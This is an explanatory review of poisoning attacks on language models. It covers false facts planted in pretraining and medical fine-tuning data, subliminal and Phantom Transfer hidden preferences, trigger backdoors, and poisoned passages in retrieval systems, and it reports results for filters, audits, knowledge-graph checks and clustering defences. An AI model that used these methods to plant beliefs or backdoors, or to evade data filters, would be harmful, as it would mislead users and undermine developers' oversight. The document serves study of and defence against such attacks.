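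*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) measured how competing true and false statements in training text affect a model's answers. The researchers continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 simple facts, such as the capital of France. Some of the text stated the right answer and some a plausible wrong one. When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the planted wrong answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half the text was false, and to over 55% when at least 90% was. The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models were becoming wrong rather than unsure. Their answers about individual facts tended to stay stable for a long period and then flip suddenly.

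The training text contained only these facts, so the percentages are shares of the text about a subject, not of a whole corpus. If 0.02% of a 100-billion-token corpus were about vaccines, that would be 20 million tokens. One million false tokens would then be 5% of the text about vaccines but only 0.001% of the corpus. False text could more easily outnumber accurate text about an obscure drug, which would have fewer mentions. However, Churina and colleagues found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, so rarity isn't the only factor.

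### Little for an anomaly score to find

Unlike planted gibberish, a false article about vaccines has ordinary grammar and vocabulary, and may differ from a true one only in its claims. It also has no repeated trigger to search for. Churina and colleagues point out that existing filters target problems such as spam and toxicity, not plausible statements that contradict established facts. A filter would need access to those facts to catch such statements. Medical experts could recognise many of the errors, but *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls it impractical and prohibitively expensive for them to screen datasets as large as those used for pretraining.

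A developer could keep out most planted articles by taking medical text only from curated sources, though TechSpot notes that even PubMed contains treatments that better evidence has since made outdated.

### Medical exams don't reveal the poison

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. These benchmarks are mostly exam questions, few of which would involve the planted claims. Models this small also usually score not much better than guessing on medical exams, so poisoning could not lower their scores much.

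Tests on larger models give stronger evidence that benchmarks can miss harmful training. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmful medical advice in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. A version trained to discourage vaccination scored 78.9% on MedQA, a set of exam questions, compared with 81.9% for one trained on clean advice. A version trained to order unnecessary scans scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart. The largest gap on any of three benchmarks was 6.5 percentage points, which a model's owner would probably not notice without a clean copy for comparison.

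A drop in a benchmark score after training is poor evidence of poisoning by itself, which is another reason to compare a model with a clean copy. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, taught a 9-billion-parameter model falsehoods about either capital cities or the spleen. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 4.4 percentage points with the capital-city falsehoods and by 8.0 with the spleen falsehoods. Models trained on true statements in the same format lost nearly as much, so the falsehoods accounted for about 0.3 points or less of each drop.

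Alber and colleagues also tried to repair their poisoned models with better prompts and instruction tuning, and neither worked.

### Comparing answers with a knowledge graph

They then turned to checking what a model writes. A biomedical knowledge graph is a database of concepts, such as drugs and diseases, joined by named relations such as "treats" or "causes". Suppose a model writes that Lopressor, a brand of the heart drug metoprolol, cures pneumonia. The check works like this:

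1. Software finds the medical terms in the answer and rewrites the claim as a triplet: (Lopressor, treats, pneumonia).
2. It matches each term to the closest concept in the graph, so "Lopressor" becomes "metoprolol".
3. It looks for the same relation between the two concepts. The graph links metoprolol to high blood pressure by "treats", but not to pneumonia.
4. It flags the answer as possibly harmful. One unsupported claim is enough.

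The last two steps are a lookup, so a poisoned or inaccurate language model can't override them. According to NYU Langone, the check runs in near real time on consumer hardware and works with any model.

It caught 91.9% of harmful passages. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* also gives an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the detection rate R with the precision P, the share of flagged passages that really are harmful:

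F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Solving for P gives about 80%, slightly below the 81.3% that the review prints. So about one flag in five was a false alarm.

In normal use the precision would be lower, because most answers are harmless. If half the test passages were harmful, a precision of 80% corresponds to a false positive rate of about 23%. At that rate, in a service where 1% of answers are harmful, only about 4% of flagged answers would be harmful. If the test had fewer harmful passages, the implied false positive rate would be lower and the share of flagged answers that are harmful would be higher. False alarms do less harm here than in a training set, since a flag could prompt a search for better evidence, but doctors who see too many will start to ignore them.

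### Scoring a claim instead of looking it up

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, built a more gradual version called FAITH. It uses a graph with 3.4 million concepts and looks for the shortest path between the two concepts in a claim, even if they have no direct link. For a claim t and a path p through concepts e₁ to eₖ, joined by relations r₁ to rₖ₋₁, the score is

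W(p, t) = S(p, t) / [ Σ exp(α·PR(eᵢ)) / u(rᵢ₋₁, r̂) + 1 / u(rₖ₋₁, r̂) ]

where the sum covers the concepts between the two ends. S measures how similar the relations on the path are to the claim's own relation r̂. PR is high for concepts with many connections, u is high for relations that often occur together in the graph, and α is a constant. A path from metoprolol to pneumonia might run through some very general concept, which would make the denominator large and the score low. FAITH averages the scores of all the claims in an answer.

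Twenty British clinicians rated answers to 16 medical questions. Their ratings correlated more strongly with FAITH's scores (0.70) than with any other automatic measure tested. FAITH was less precise about individual errors. When clinicians marked the worst claim in an answer, FAITH gave that claim one of its five lowest scores 83.6% of the time. The errors were ordinary model mistakes, because Zhou and colleagues did not test poisoned models.

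### What the graph leaves out

The two checks treat missing concepts differently. Alber and colleagues' check counts an unsupported claim as suspect, so it will flag a true finding that is too recent to be in the graph. FAITH labels a claim "unverifiable" if it can't match the terms and excludes the claim from the score, so a falsehood about something new can go undetected.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in blogs and preprints. In the preprints, she thanked the crew of the Starship Enterprise and stated that the entire paper was made up. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called the condition "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini and ChatGPT also treated it as real, according to Smithsonian Magazine. A peer-reviewed paper later cited it. FAITH would presumably leave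 such a disease unscored, while the stricter check would flag it.

The chatbots probably got the made-up disease from live web search, either instead of or in addition to poisoned training data. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that the chatbots picked up the blogs immediately, which fits search better than pretraining. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for systems that retrieve documents, attacks at the point of use are often more pressing than poisoned training data.

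A graph can also support a claim that is dangerous for a particular patient. Yang and colleagues' poisoned models recommended ibuprofen to people with kidney disease. Any medical graph would contain the true claim "ibuprofen treats pain", but that triplet doesn't include the patient's condition. A check against the graph can miss wrong doses and omissions for the same reason. Many fields, such as local law or recent politics, have no comparable graph.

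A model may also repeat a planted claim without its original details. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts that falsely reported 183 arrests for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related offences, but charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 for a model trained on neutral text. Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

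### Larger and later models

The largest model that Churina and colleagues tested, with 7 billion parameters, was the worst affected. It adopted about 64% of the planted answers at the highest levels of poison. Graf and colleagues found that planted preferences faded more in larger models, but they had fine-tuned those models on clean data after poisoning them.

Yang and colleagues tested much bigger models, but they poisoned the fine-tuning data, where the false examples made up a far larger share of the text than in pretraining. GPT-4o recommended a COVID-19 vaccine to 99.5% of test patients after training on 1,000 clean examples, but to 20.4% after training on 1,000 poisoned ones. For Llama-3.3 70B, the rate fell from 100% to 12.9%, and its recommendations of a dangerous drug combination rose from 5.5% to 94.5%. Llama-3.3 was more vulnerable than the older Llama-2 models, and GPT-4o was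 no more robust than GPT-4. The attack needed a large share of poisoned examples. For recommendations of some unnecessary scans, its effect kept growing until about three quarters of the examples were poisoned.

Rewording the patients' notes before giving them to GPT-4o reduced the fine-tuning attack's success rate by an average of 43 percentage points. When the attacker also trained on reworded notes, the reduction was only about 10 points.

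Tian and Rizoiu compared eight models with up to 48 billion parameters, and measured decisions as well as answers. They trained each model on 1,000 false statements per country about its capital. The model then answered seven yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained the capital, and a fixed rule used the answers to choose one of eight cities. Asked directly, every model preferred the false capital at least 95% of the time. In the game, the results were quite different:

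| Model | False capital chosen, after true / false training | Right capital chosen, after true / false training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 1.8% / 4.9% | 91.4% / 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |
| Kimi-Linear, 48 billion | 2.6% / 6.4% | 84.2% / 78.9% |

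Larger models did better within the Qwen2.5 family, but not reliably across families. Gemma lost 26 percentage points of accuracy, and most of its extra mistakes were cities other than the planted ones. If medical models behave similarly, a false claim about one drug could lead to bad advice that never mentions the claim, so a fact-checker would have nothing to match.

Further training on true statements didn't always fix a model's decisions, even when it corrected the facts. In one experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones. After further training on the truth, the models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but chose it in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than picking a card at random. Clean models given the same extra training chose it in 88.4% of games. When the false statements were added alongside the true ones instead, accuracy after correction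 was 82.7%, down from 88.8%. Web poisoning is closer to this milder case, because an attacker can publish new pages but can't remove the accurate ones.

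## Fine-tuning examples that carry a hidden preference

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a preference from training data that never mentions the subject of that preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. One model, the teacher, generates the data, and another, the student, trains on it and acquires one of the teacher's preferences. Developers often train models on the output of other models, to build a smaller model or to produce data cheaply, so an attacker who supplies such output could use the effect for poisoning. Unlike a false medical claim, which has to appear in the training text, a preference passed on this way leaves a fact-checker with nothing to look up.

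### A preference for cats in lists of numbers

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) that tells it, for example, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers without the system prompt. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats much more often than before training.

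Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. The effect nearly disappeared when they trained Qwen on numbers from GPT-4o. An attacker would therefore have to know which model the victim uses and generate the data with that model.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain both the effect and this limit. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its answers in some direction. Blank and colleagues computed one for each preference:

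v = average over prompts x of [ h(preference, x) − h(neutral, x) ]

where h is the model's representation of a prompt x, preceded by a system prompt that either states the preference or is neutral. When they removed v from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Training had given the student a similar vector of its own, and cancelling that one removed more than half of its preference.

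Adding the vector v to the model changes everything it writes, including, very slightly, which digits it picks. A student can predict those digits better by learning v, which also changes its answers about animals. Another model represents cats in a different direction, so v doesn't help it predict the numbers. This also explains why some preferences don't transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither adding the vector directly to the model nor training on the numbers affected its stated favourite.

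How robust the effect is remains in dispute. Nief and colleagues trace it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r limits how complex the change to the weights can be, and α sets its size. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. Both weakened at higher ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trained. The system prompt also had to match the one used in training. A student model trained on data from a teacher model with a preference for wolves named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the matching prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

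A post on the forum LessWrong, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, disputes that this makes the effect an artefact. The effect needed many more distinct examples at high ranks, and in a second kind of training it grew with rank. It doesn't always depend on a shared model either. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), preferences for particular trees and colours passed between small models of different sizes and families when the student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token, which an attacker who publishes only text can't supply.

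### Short answers that favour a country or a religion

*Phantom Transfer*, by Draganov, Dur and colleagues, describes an attack that works across models using ordinary text. It replaces the lists of numbers with 52,000 everyday requests from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. The researchers told the teacher to favour a target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom) and to answer in as few words as possible. They then deleted every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns related to the target or in which a language model detected any positive sentiment towards it. Most of the remaining answers were things like unit conversions, short lists and one-line definitions.

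To measure success, the researchers asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, president, leader or country. With Google's Gemma-3 as the teacher, four students named the target in 51% of answers on average. With GPT-4.1, the average was 37%, partly because GPT-4.1 failed to produce a working pro-Stalin dataset. Students trained on equally short answers from a neutral teacher almost never named the targets.

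The students rarely named the target as their least favourite, so they had acquired a preference for it, not just a habit of mentioning it. Training on numbers gave a different result in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). When a student trained on numbers from a cat-loving teacher served as an image generator's text encoder, the generator drew more cats, but a cat-hating teacher had about the same effect.

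The attack works well for only some targets. Draganov and colleagues also made datasets favouring 30 public figures and asked more open-ended questions, such as who the model's hero was. The largest student model named Neil Armstrong 54 percentage points more often than before and Nelson Mandela 48 points more often. For 19 of the 30 figures, the gain was less than 10 points. Smaller versions of the same student were affected less.

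The attack also lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, which an owner with a clean model for comparison might notice. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on Gemma's neutral answers, but 23% to 36% after training on the poisoned ones. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher, the gap was 7 to 14 points.

### Why other models pick it up

Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn many of the same associations from their pretraining text, such as between a country and certain phrases. A teacher told to favour the country would use those phrases slightly more, and any student with the same associations could pick up the pattern. This fits their finding that open-ended requests, which leave the teacher more choice, worked much better than narrower ones. They haven't identified which phrases or other features are responsible.

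Steering vectors don't seem to explain this version. When the researchers steered the teacher instead of prompting it and didn't filter its answers, many answers openly praised the target, but the students trained on them still named it less than 20% of the time in most tests. A commenter on the team's earlier post, *Subliminal learning across models*, would reserve "subliminal learning" for effects that don't transfer between models and call this one "subtle generalization".

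*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) gives a more general theory. According to MIT lecture notes on this theory, many weak correlations in fine-tuning data can add up to a change in behaviour, and the data probably amplifies a tendency the model already had. The theory led to a method that selects existing examples instead of writing new ones. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used this method to pick 25,000 pairs of better and worse answers from a public collection of 740,000. Training on the selected pairs made several unrelated models more sycophantic or more hostile to humans, depending on the selection. A hash check on individual items would have passed every pair, because each was a genuine item from the collection.

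If the signal consists of many weak correlations, a single example contains very little of it, so a filter that judges examples one at a time has almost no evidence to use.

### Filters told how the attack works

Draganov and colleagues first checked that their filters could catch other attacks. One filter looked for words that appeared much more often than in a reference dataset. Another used a language model to read a sample of the data, describe anything suspicious, and then check every example for it. Both caught all the poisoned examples in a conventional backdoor dataset, with false positive rates of 0% and 6%.

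They also built an informed version of each filter. The informed word filter used clean answers from the same teacher as its reference, and the informed judge received a full description of the attack, including the target. The table gives detection rates on the answers Gemma-3 wrote.

| Filter | Reagan | Catholicism | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 4.3% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
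| Word frequency, informed | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Judge | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Judge, informed | 2.3% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 5.8% |

On a clean dataset, the uninformed filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of examples, and the uninformed judge flagged a larger share of clean answers than of poisoned ones. The word filter responded to irrelevant features such as code formatting.

The judge's failure is less surprising given that the attackers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, with a similar description of the attack, to clean their dataset. The model rated every answer three times, and the attackers kept only those that scored zero each time. This filtering had already removed the kind of answers the informed judge was meant to detect. The test fairly simulates an attacker who knows the defence, but a stronger or differently instructed judge might find more.

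Even a filter with a low detection rate could help if it removed the most influential examples, so the researchers retrained GPT-4.1 Mini after each defence. As a control, they randomly deleted 10% of the data.

| Defence | Reagan | Catholicism | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 78% | 66% | 59% | 36% |
| Judge, informed | 68% | 46% | 55% | 32% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 56% | 49% | 30% |
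| Spectral signatures | 78% | 72% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 57% | 36% |
| Paraphrasing | 24% | 32% | 22% | 52% |
| Trained classifier | 56% | 34% | 0% | 36% |

Activation clustering lowered the attack success rate for all four targets, by 6 to 14 percentage points. Each test had 50 questions and each result came from one training run, so chance could explain any one of these differences, though it is less likely to explain all four.

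The cluster filters were also at an unusual disadvantage, because Draganov and colleagues applied them to representations from a separate, general-purpose text model that had never seen the poisoned data. Those representations mainly reflect what an answer is about, which the attack leaves almost unchanged. The filters' inventors had used representations from a network already trained on the poisoned data, where the backdoor had pulled marked images away from the rest. The result shows that the version Draganov and colleagues tested, which needs less computation, fails, but it doesn't show how the original filters would do.

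Paraphrasing uses another language model to rewrite every answer, poisoned or not, in the hope of destroying any pattern in the wording. Across all four students, it lowered the average success rate from 56% to 36%, more than any other defence tested on all four. However, most of the effect remained, and GPT-4.1 Mini's preference for the United Kingdom became stronger. Some of the signal probably lies in the content of the teacher's answers, which a faithful paraphrase preserves.

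The last defence was a small language model trained to sort answers into five classes, one for clean answers and one for each target. It had 12,000 labelled examples of each class, which no real defender would have. It classified 40% of new examples correctly, twice the rate of guessing, and was best at recognising the Stalin data. Deleting everything it didn't classify as clean stopped the Stalin attack completely and weakened two others. The smaller amount of training data doesn't explain the Stalin result, since 9,346 Stalin examples remained, and the preference for the United Kingdom survived with only 4,266 examples left.

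### When the whole dataset is poisoned

Draganov and colleagues conclude from these results that defenders can't rely on filtering the data, even if they know exactly how the attack works. The experiments support a narrower claim, because in most of them every example in the dataset was poisoned. Cluster filters need a clean majority, and even a perfect filter would have deleted the whole dataset in those experiments.

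The attack also seems to need a large share of the data. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so the attack's strength depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than the number. Backdoors differ in this respect, since Souly and colleagues found that they need a near-constant number of poisoned examples. Ordinary answers contain the same kinds of wording and probably counteract the preference. Someone who publishes an entire fine-tuning dataset could easily poison a large share of it, but one contributor among thousands could not. A developer can weaken the attack by mixing in enough data from a source they trust.

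A wholly poisoned dataset may be easier to recognise than the individual examples in it. Suppose a classifier flags 25% of clean answers and 30% of poisoned ones, which makes it almost useless for sorting individual answers. It would flag about 2,500 of 10,000 clean answers, with a standard deviation of about 43, and about 3,000 of 10,000 poisoned ones. That difference is far too large to be chance. The defender would still need comparable clean data and some idea of the target, but the trained classifier's results suggest that traces of this size exist.

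Draganov and colleagues didn't test the examples on human reviewers. The examples looked harmless to the researchers, and a reviewer reading answers one by one would probably agree, but someone comparing hundreds of answers from two datasets might notice a difference in tone. The attack has also been tested only on very short answers, which help to hide the preference, but few developers want a model that always answers so briefly.

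### Two per cent poison in crowdsourced data

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, a September 2026 study by Furukawa and Oprea, tested filters on data that was mostly clean, unlike the data in those tests. Its poison makes a model reveal questions that other people contributed to the training set, rather than planting a preference. The attacker submits ordinary mathematics problems with answers, plus extra exchanges in which the reply to a request for a problem on some topic is one of those problems. The model learns from these exchanges to answer such requests with problems from its training data, including ones the attacker has never seen.

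Without poisoning, the attacker could recover 2.4% of other people's questions almost word for word from one model. With 50 poisoned examples among about 5,000, that share rose to 8.8%. For another model, it rose from 1.9% to 5.9%.

Furukawa and Oprea then tested filters on a mixture with 100 poisoned examples. They compared them by F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate and is 1 for a perfect filter and 0 for one that finds nothing. The best result came from a detector called CVDD, which learns what normal text looks like, applied to the replies alone:

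F1 = 2 × 0.369 × 0.388 / (0.369 + 0.388) = 0.378

CVDD flagged about 100 examples, of which about 38 were poisoned. Random selection would have found two. But about 60 poisoned examples remained, more than the 50 that had been enough for the attack. The language-model judge had an F1 score of 0.024.

None of these filters used any information about the attack. The judge rated each example for relevance, safety and privacy, and a request for a math problem is harmless by those standards. A filter designed for this attack could look for such requests, so this poison may be much easier to remove than Phantom Transfer's once someone has described it.

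### Questioning the finished model

Draganov and colleagues recommend auditing models after training as well as filtering data. They tried three kinds of audit on students trained to favour Reagan. The simplest was to ask a model directly about its favourite thing, its loyalties and what it should or shouldn't mention. A second language model, GPT-5, then checked the answers for signs that something was wrong. It flagged all four poisoned students in every evaluation, and an unpoisoned model in 30% of evaluations.

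Making a model finish a sentence about its loyalties raised suspicion in 60% of evaluations for one student model and 100% for another, compared with 40% for the control. Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions another, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores.

Direct questions may work less well than these results suggest. The control was always a version of Gemma-3, even when the poisoned model was GPT-4.1 or OLMo-2, so part of the difference between the poisoned model and the control could come from how those models normally answer. The judge was also better at detecting a problem than at identifying it. Its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of evaluations for GPT-4.1, 30% for Gemma-3 and none for the other two. And if one model in 100 were poisoned, and an audit flagged every poisoned model and 30% of clean ones, only about 3% of the flagged models would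 be poisoned.

A backdoor makes the audit much harder. In this version, half the dataset was clean. In the other half, the requests had a hidden slant towards Reagan and the answers had a hidden slant towards Catholicism. The students favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger mostly sees the model's ordinary behaviour. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing removed the backdoor. Direct questions raised suspicion in 20% of evaluations for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 Mini, 80% for Gemma-3 and none for OLMo-2, compared with 10% for the control. No explanation mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

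### Recovering the teacher's instructions

Hu, Koyejo and Potts developed a check called SALVE that examines the dataset as a whole and doesn't need a clean majority. If the teacher wrote its answers under a hidden system prompt, that prompt should make the answers more probable than any other would. The defender therefore looks for the system prompt s with the lowest loss

L(s) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, s)

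where xᵢ and yᵢ are the requests and answers in the dataset and p comes from a model that hasn't trained on them. Hu, Koyejo and Potts proved that, with unlimited and unfiltered data, the teacher's real prompt has the lowest loss under mild conditions.

Trying every possible prompt would take too long, so SALVE puts 128 lists of numbers in place of words in the system prompt and adjusts them by ordinary training. It then instructs the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the numbers into sentences. The output is often generic, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time and keeps the versions with the lowest loss.

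SALVE, a prompt-search method, named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists from teacher models told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The earlier method it builds on did so in 17 runs, and seven other prompt-search methods never did. SALVE also worked on data that had barely changed the student model. Standard training on the numbers had little effect on two Llama models, but they acquired the preferences when the researchers trained them differently. A dataset that leaves one model unchanged may therefore still affect another model trained on it.

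When the preference pairs were selected for sycophancy or hostility, at least one of three runs usually produced a prompt from which another language model could identify the hidden trait. Randomly chosen pairs almost always produced generic prompts, which suggests that false positives may be rare. The recovered text can include invented details, and one prompt about flattery included unrelated text about carbohydrates.

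Hu, Koyejo and Potts studied only datasets built to have these effects, and warn that a single prompt may capture only the most obvious effect. The most obvious feature of Phantom Transfer's data is its short answers, so SALVE might recover an instruction to be brief and miss the preference.

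## Poisoned documents in retrieval systems and agent memory

The attacks on language models described so far all work through training. An attacker can also add a few documents to the collection that a model searches when it answers a question. The model reads only a handful of passages for each answer, so there is much less text to check than in a training set.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

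The usual design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The owner cuts a collection of documents into short passages, and a network called an encoder turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question Q, an encoder does the same to the question, and the system scores every stored passage T by

S(Q, T) = f(Q) · g(T)

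where f and g are the encoders for questions and passages. The system fetches the k passages with the highest scores, often five or ten, and gives them to the model along with the question. The owner can add this morning's news or a company's files without retraining anything. So can anyone else who is able to edit a wiki page in the collection, publish a page that a crawler copies, or upload a file.

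In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) argue that a planted passage must score high enough for the system to fetch it and must then lead the model to give the false answer. They tested these two conditions separately on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. Passages written only to match the question made up nearly all of those fetched but changed just 3% of the answers, while passages written only to mislead the model made up about half of those fetched and changed 69%. Passages written to do both changed 97%.

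### Five passages among millions

In the main experiment, Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions from each of three datasets. For each question, they picked a false answer and planted five passages. Their attacker couldn't see the stored passages, the encoders or the model.

| Dataset | Stored passages | Attack success rate, PaLM 2 | Attack success rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% |
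| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 92% |

The attack worked about as well on a chatbot that searched 21 million passages from Wikipedia. A large collection gives little protection, because a planted passage competes only with the few passages close to the same question. The planted passages also had little effect on other questions. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 unrelated questions, the system fetched a planted passage for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

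These success rates come from a setting that favours the attacker. The system fetched five passages and the attacker had planted five, so usually all the fetched passages were false. When the system fetched 50 passages, the success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%, which is still high given that only about a tenth of the text was false. The attack succeeded 52% to 72% of the time against an agent that could search several times before answering.

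Zou and colleagues then tested three simple defenses. A perplexity filter, which flags unpredictable text, could catch most of the planted passages only by also flagging a large share of the clean ones, because a language model had written the planted passages fluently. Removing exact duplicates by comparing SHA-256 hashes made no difference, since no two planted passages were identical. Rewording the user's question before the search helped slightly, lowering the attack's success rates with PaLM 2 to between 79% and 93%.

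### One passage against newer models

An attacker may be able to plant only one passage. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced a single-passage attack that presents the false answer as a recent correction to older sources. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared it with other single-passage attacks on eight models. The attack introduced in *DenialRAG* mentions the right answer and gives a reason to reject it. Another attack in the comparison gives the model an instruction, so it is closer to prompt injection than to planting a false fact. The system fetched five passages for each question, and the test used only questions that it had answered correctly before the attack. The table gives the range of success rates across the same three datasets.

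| Model | Plain false statement | False correction | Right answer denied | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25–44% | 36–57% | 41–61% | 36–59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40–66% | 80–91% | 62–77% | 91–99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30–46% | 69–91% | 31–44% | 53–57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 35–49% | 46–60% | 48–60% | 34–43% |

Newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o in every column. GPT-5.5 resisted most of the attacks better than GPT-5.2 but often accepted a false correction. Training a model not to accept false corrections is hard because people use retrieval so that the model will prefer newer information to what it learned in training.

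The true success rates are probably somewhat lower, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it.

There is less evidence on other current models. *Architecture Matters* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences in which systems based on Anthropic's Claude were markedly more resistant than the rest. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), however, an attack succeeded in nine of 15 trials on Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with seven on GPT-5.3 and 14 on Llama 4. Fifteen trials are too few to rank Claude against GPT-5.3. Only one of the 15 trials on Claude led to a safety violation, which means many of the successful attacks did little harm.

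### Clustering the fetched passages

When an attacker plants several passages to support the same false answer, the passages tend to resemble one another. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this resemblance in a filter similar to activation clustering. The filter runs k-means with two groups on the retrieved passages and looks for a group whose members are unusually similar.

Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and the system retrieves five passages. Three are planted and give the year as 1962, while a local history and an engineering record correctly give 1958. Each pair of planted passages is 0.2 apart, and every other pair is 0.8 apart. k-means separates the three planted passages from the two correct ones, because that split has the smallest total squared distance to the group centres, 0.36. The next best split, which moves one correct passage in with the planted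 ones, gives 0.51. The filter then deletes the tighter group, leaving the model with the two passages that give the correct year.

Suppose only one of the five passages is planted and all five lie 0.8 apart. Every split into two groups gives the same total, 0.96, so the grouping is arbitrary and deleting either group could remove legitimate passages. To avoid this, TrustRAG also measures how much wording the passages in a group share. If the overlap is low, it keeps the group, including any planted passage in it.

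In a second stage, the model first generates information about the question without looking anything up. It then compares this with the remaining passages, discards conflicting claims, and selects which source to rely on. Zhou and colleagues tested both stages on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The table gives attack success rates, including those for RobustRAG, a voting method.

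| Planted passages out of five | No defence | TrustRAG, clustering only | TrustRAG, both stages | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% | 27% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% | 46% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% | 63% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% | 75% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% | 83% |

Clustering works well here even when most of the passages are planted, because it detects passages that are very similar to each other, however many there are. Even when all five passages were planted, accuracy was 67%, close to the 70% the model achieved without retrieval. The filter probably deleted nearly all the passages and left the model to answer from what it learned in training.

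The second stage also relies on the model's memory, and the model can often answer these questions without help. It would have nothing to compare with a planted passage about a company's internal prices or yesterday's court ruling. Zhurekbay and colleagues found TrustRAG much weaker against a single passage even on familiar questions. With GPT-5.2, a plain false statement succeeded 39% to 60% of the time, and an instruction succeeded 75% to 87% of the time. The two teams used different models and questions, and perhaps different versions of the method, so it is unclear which result is more typical. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also reports that TrustRAG wrongly flags many honest passages.

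### Varied poison and honest agreement

An attacker can weaken clustering by making the planted passages less alike. In the bridge example, if the planted passages were 0.7 apart instead of 0.2, the right split would total 0.81 and the next best 0.85. k-means might still find the groups, but the planted group would no longer look unusually tight. When Zhou and colleagues varied the meaning, logic and style of the planted passages, the attack's success rate against both stages rose from 1% to only 8–9% with four or five planted passages, but they hadn't designed the variations to get past the filter.

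Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, ran that harder test on a newer clustering filter. GuardRAG fetches ten passages, removes near-duplicates, and groups the rest with a distance threshold that it sets separately for each question. Among the groups with at least three passages, it deletes the one with the highest score

r · log(n + 1) / σ

where r is the group's similarity to the question, n is its size and σ is the average distance to its centre. With five planted passages among the ten, GuardRAG cut the success rate of Zou and colleagues' attack on GPT-5 to between 0% and 6%.

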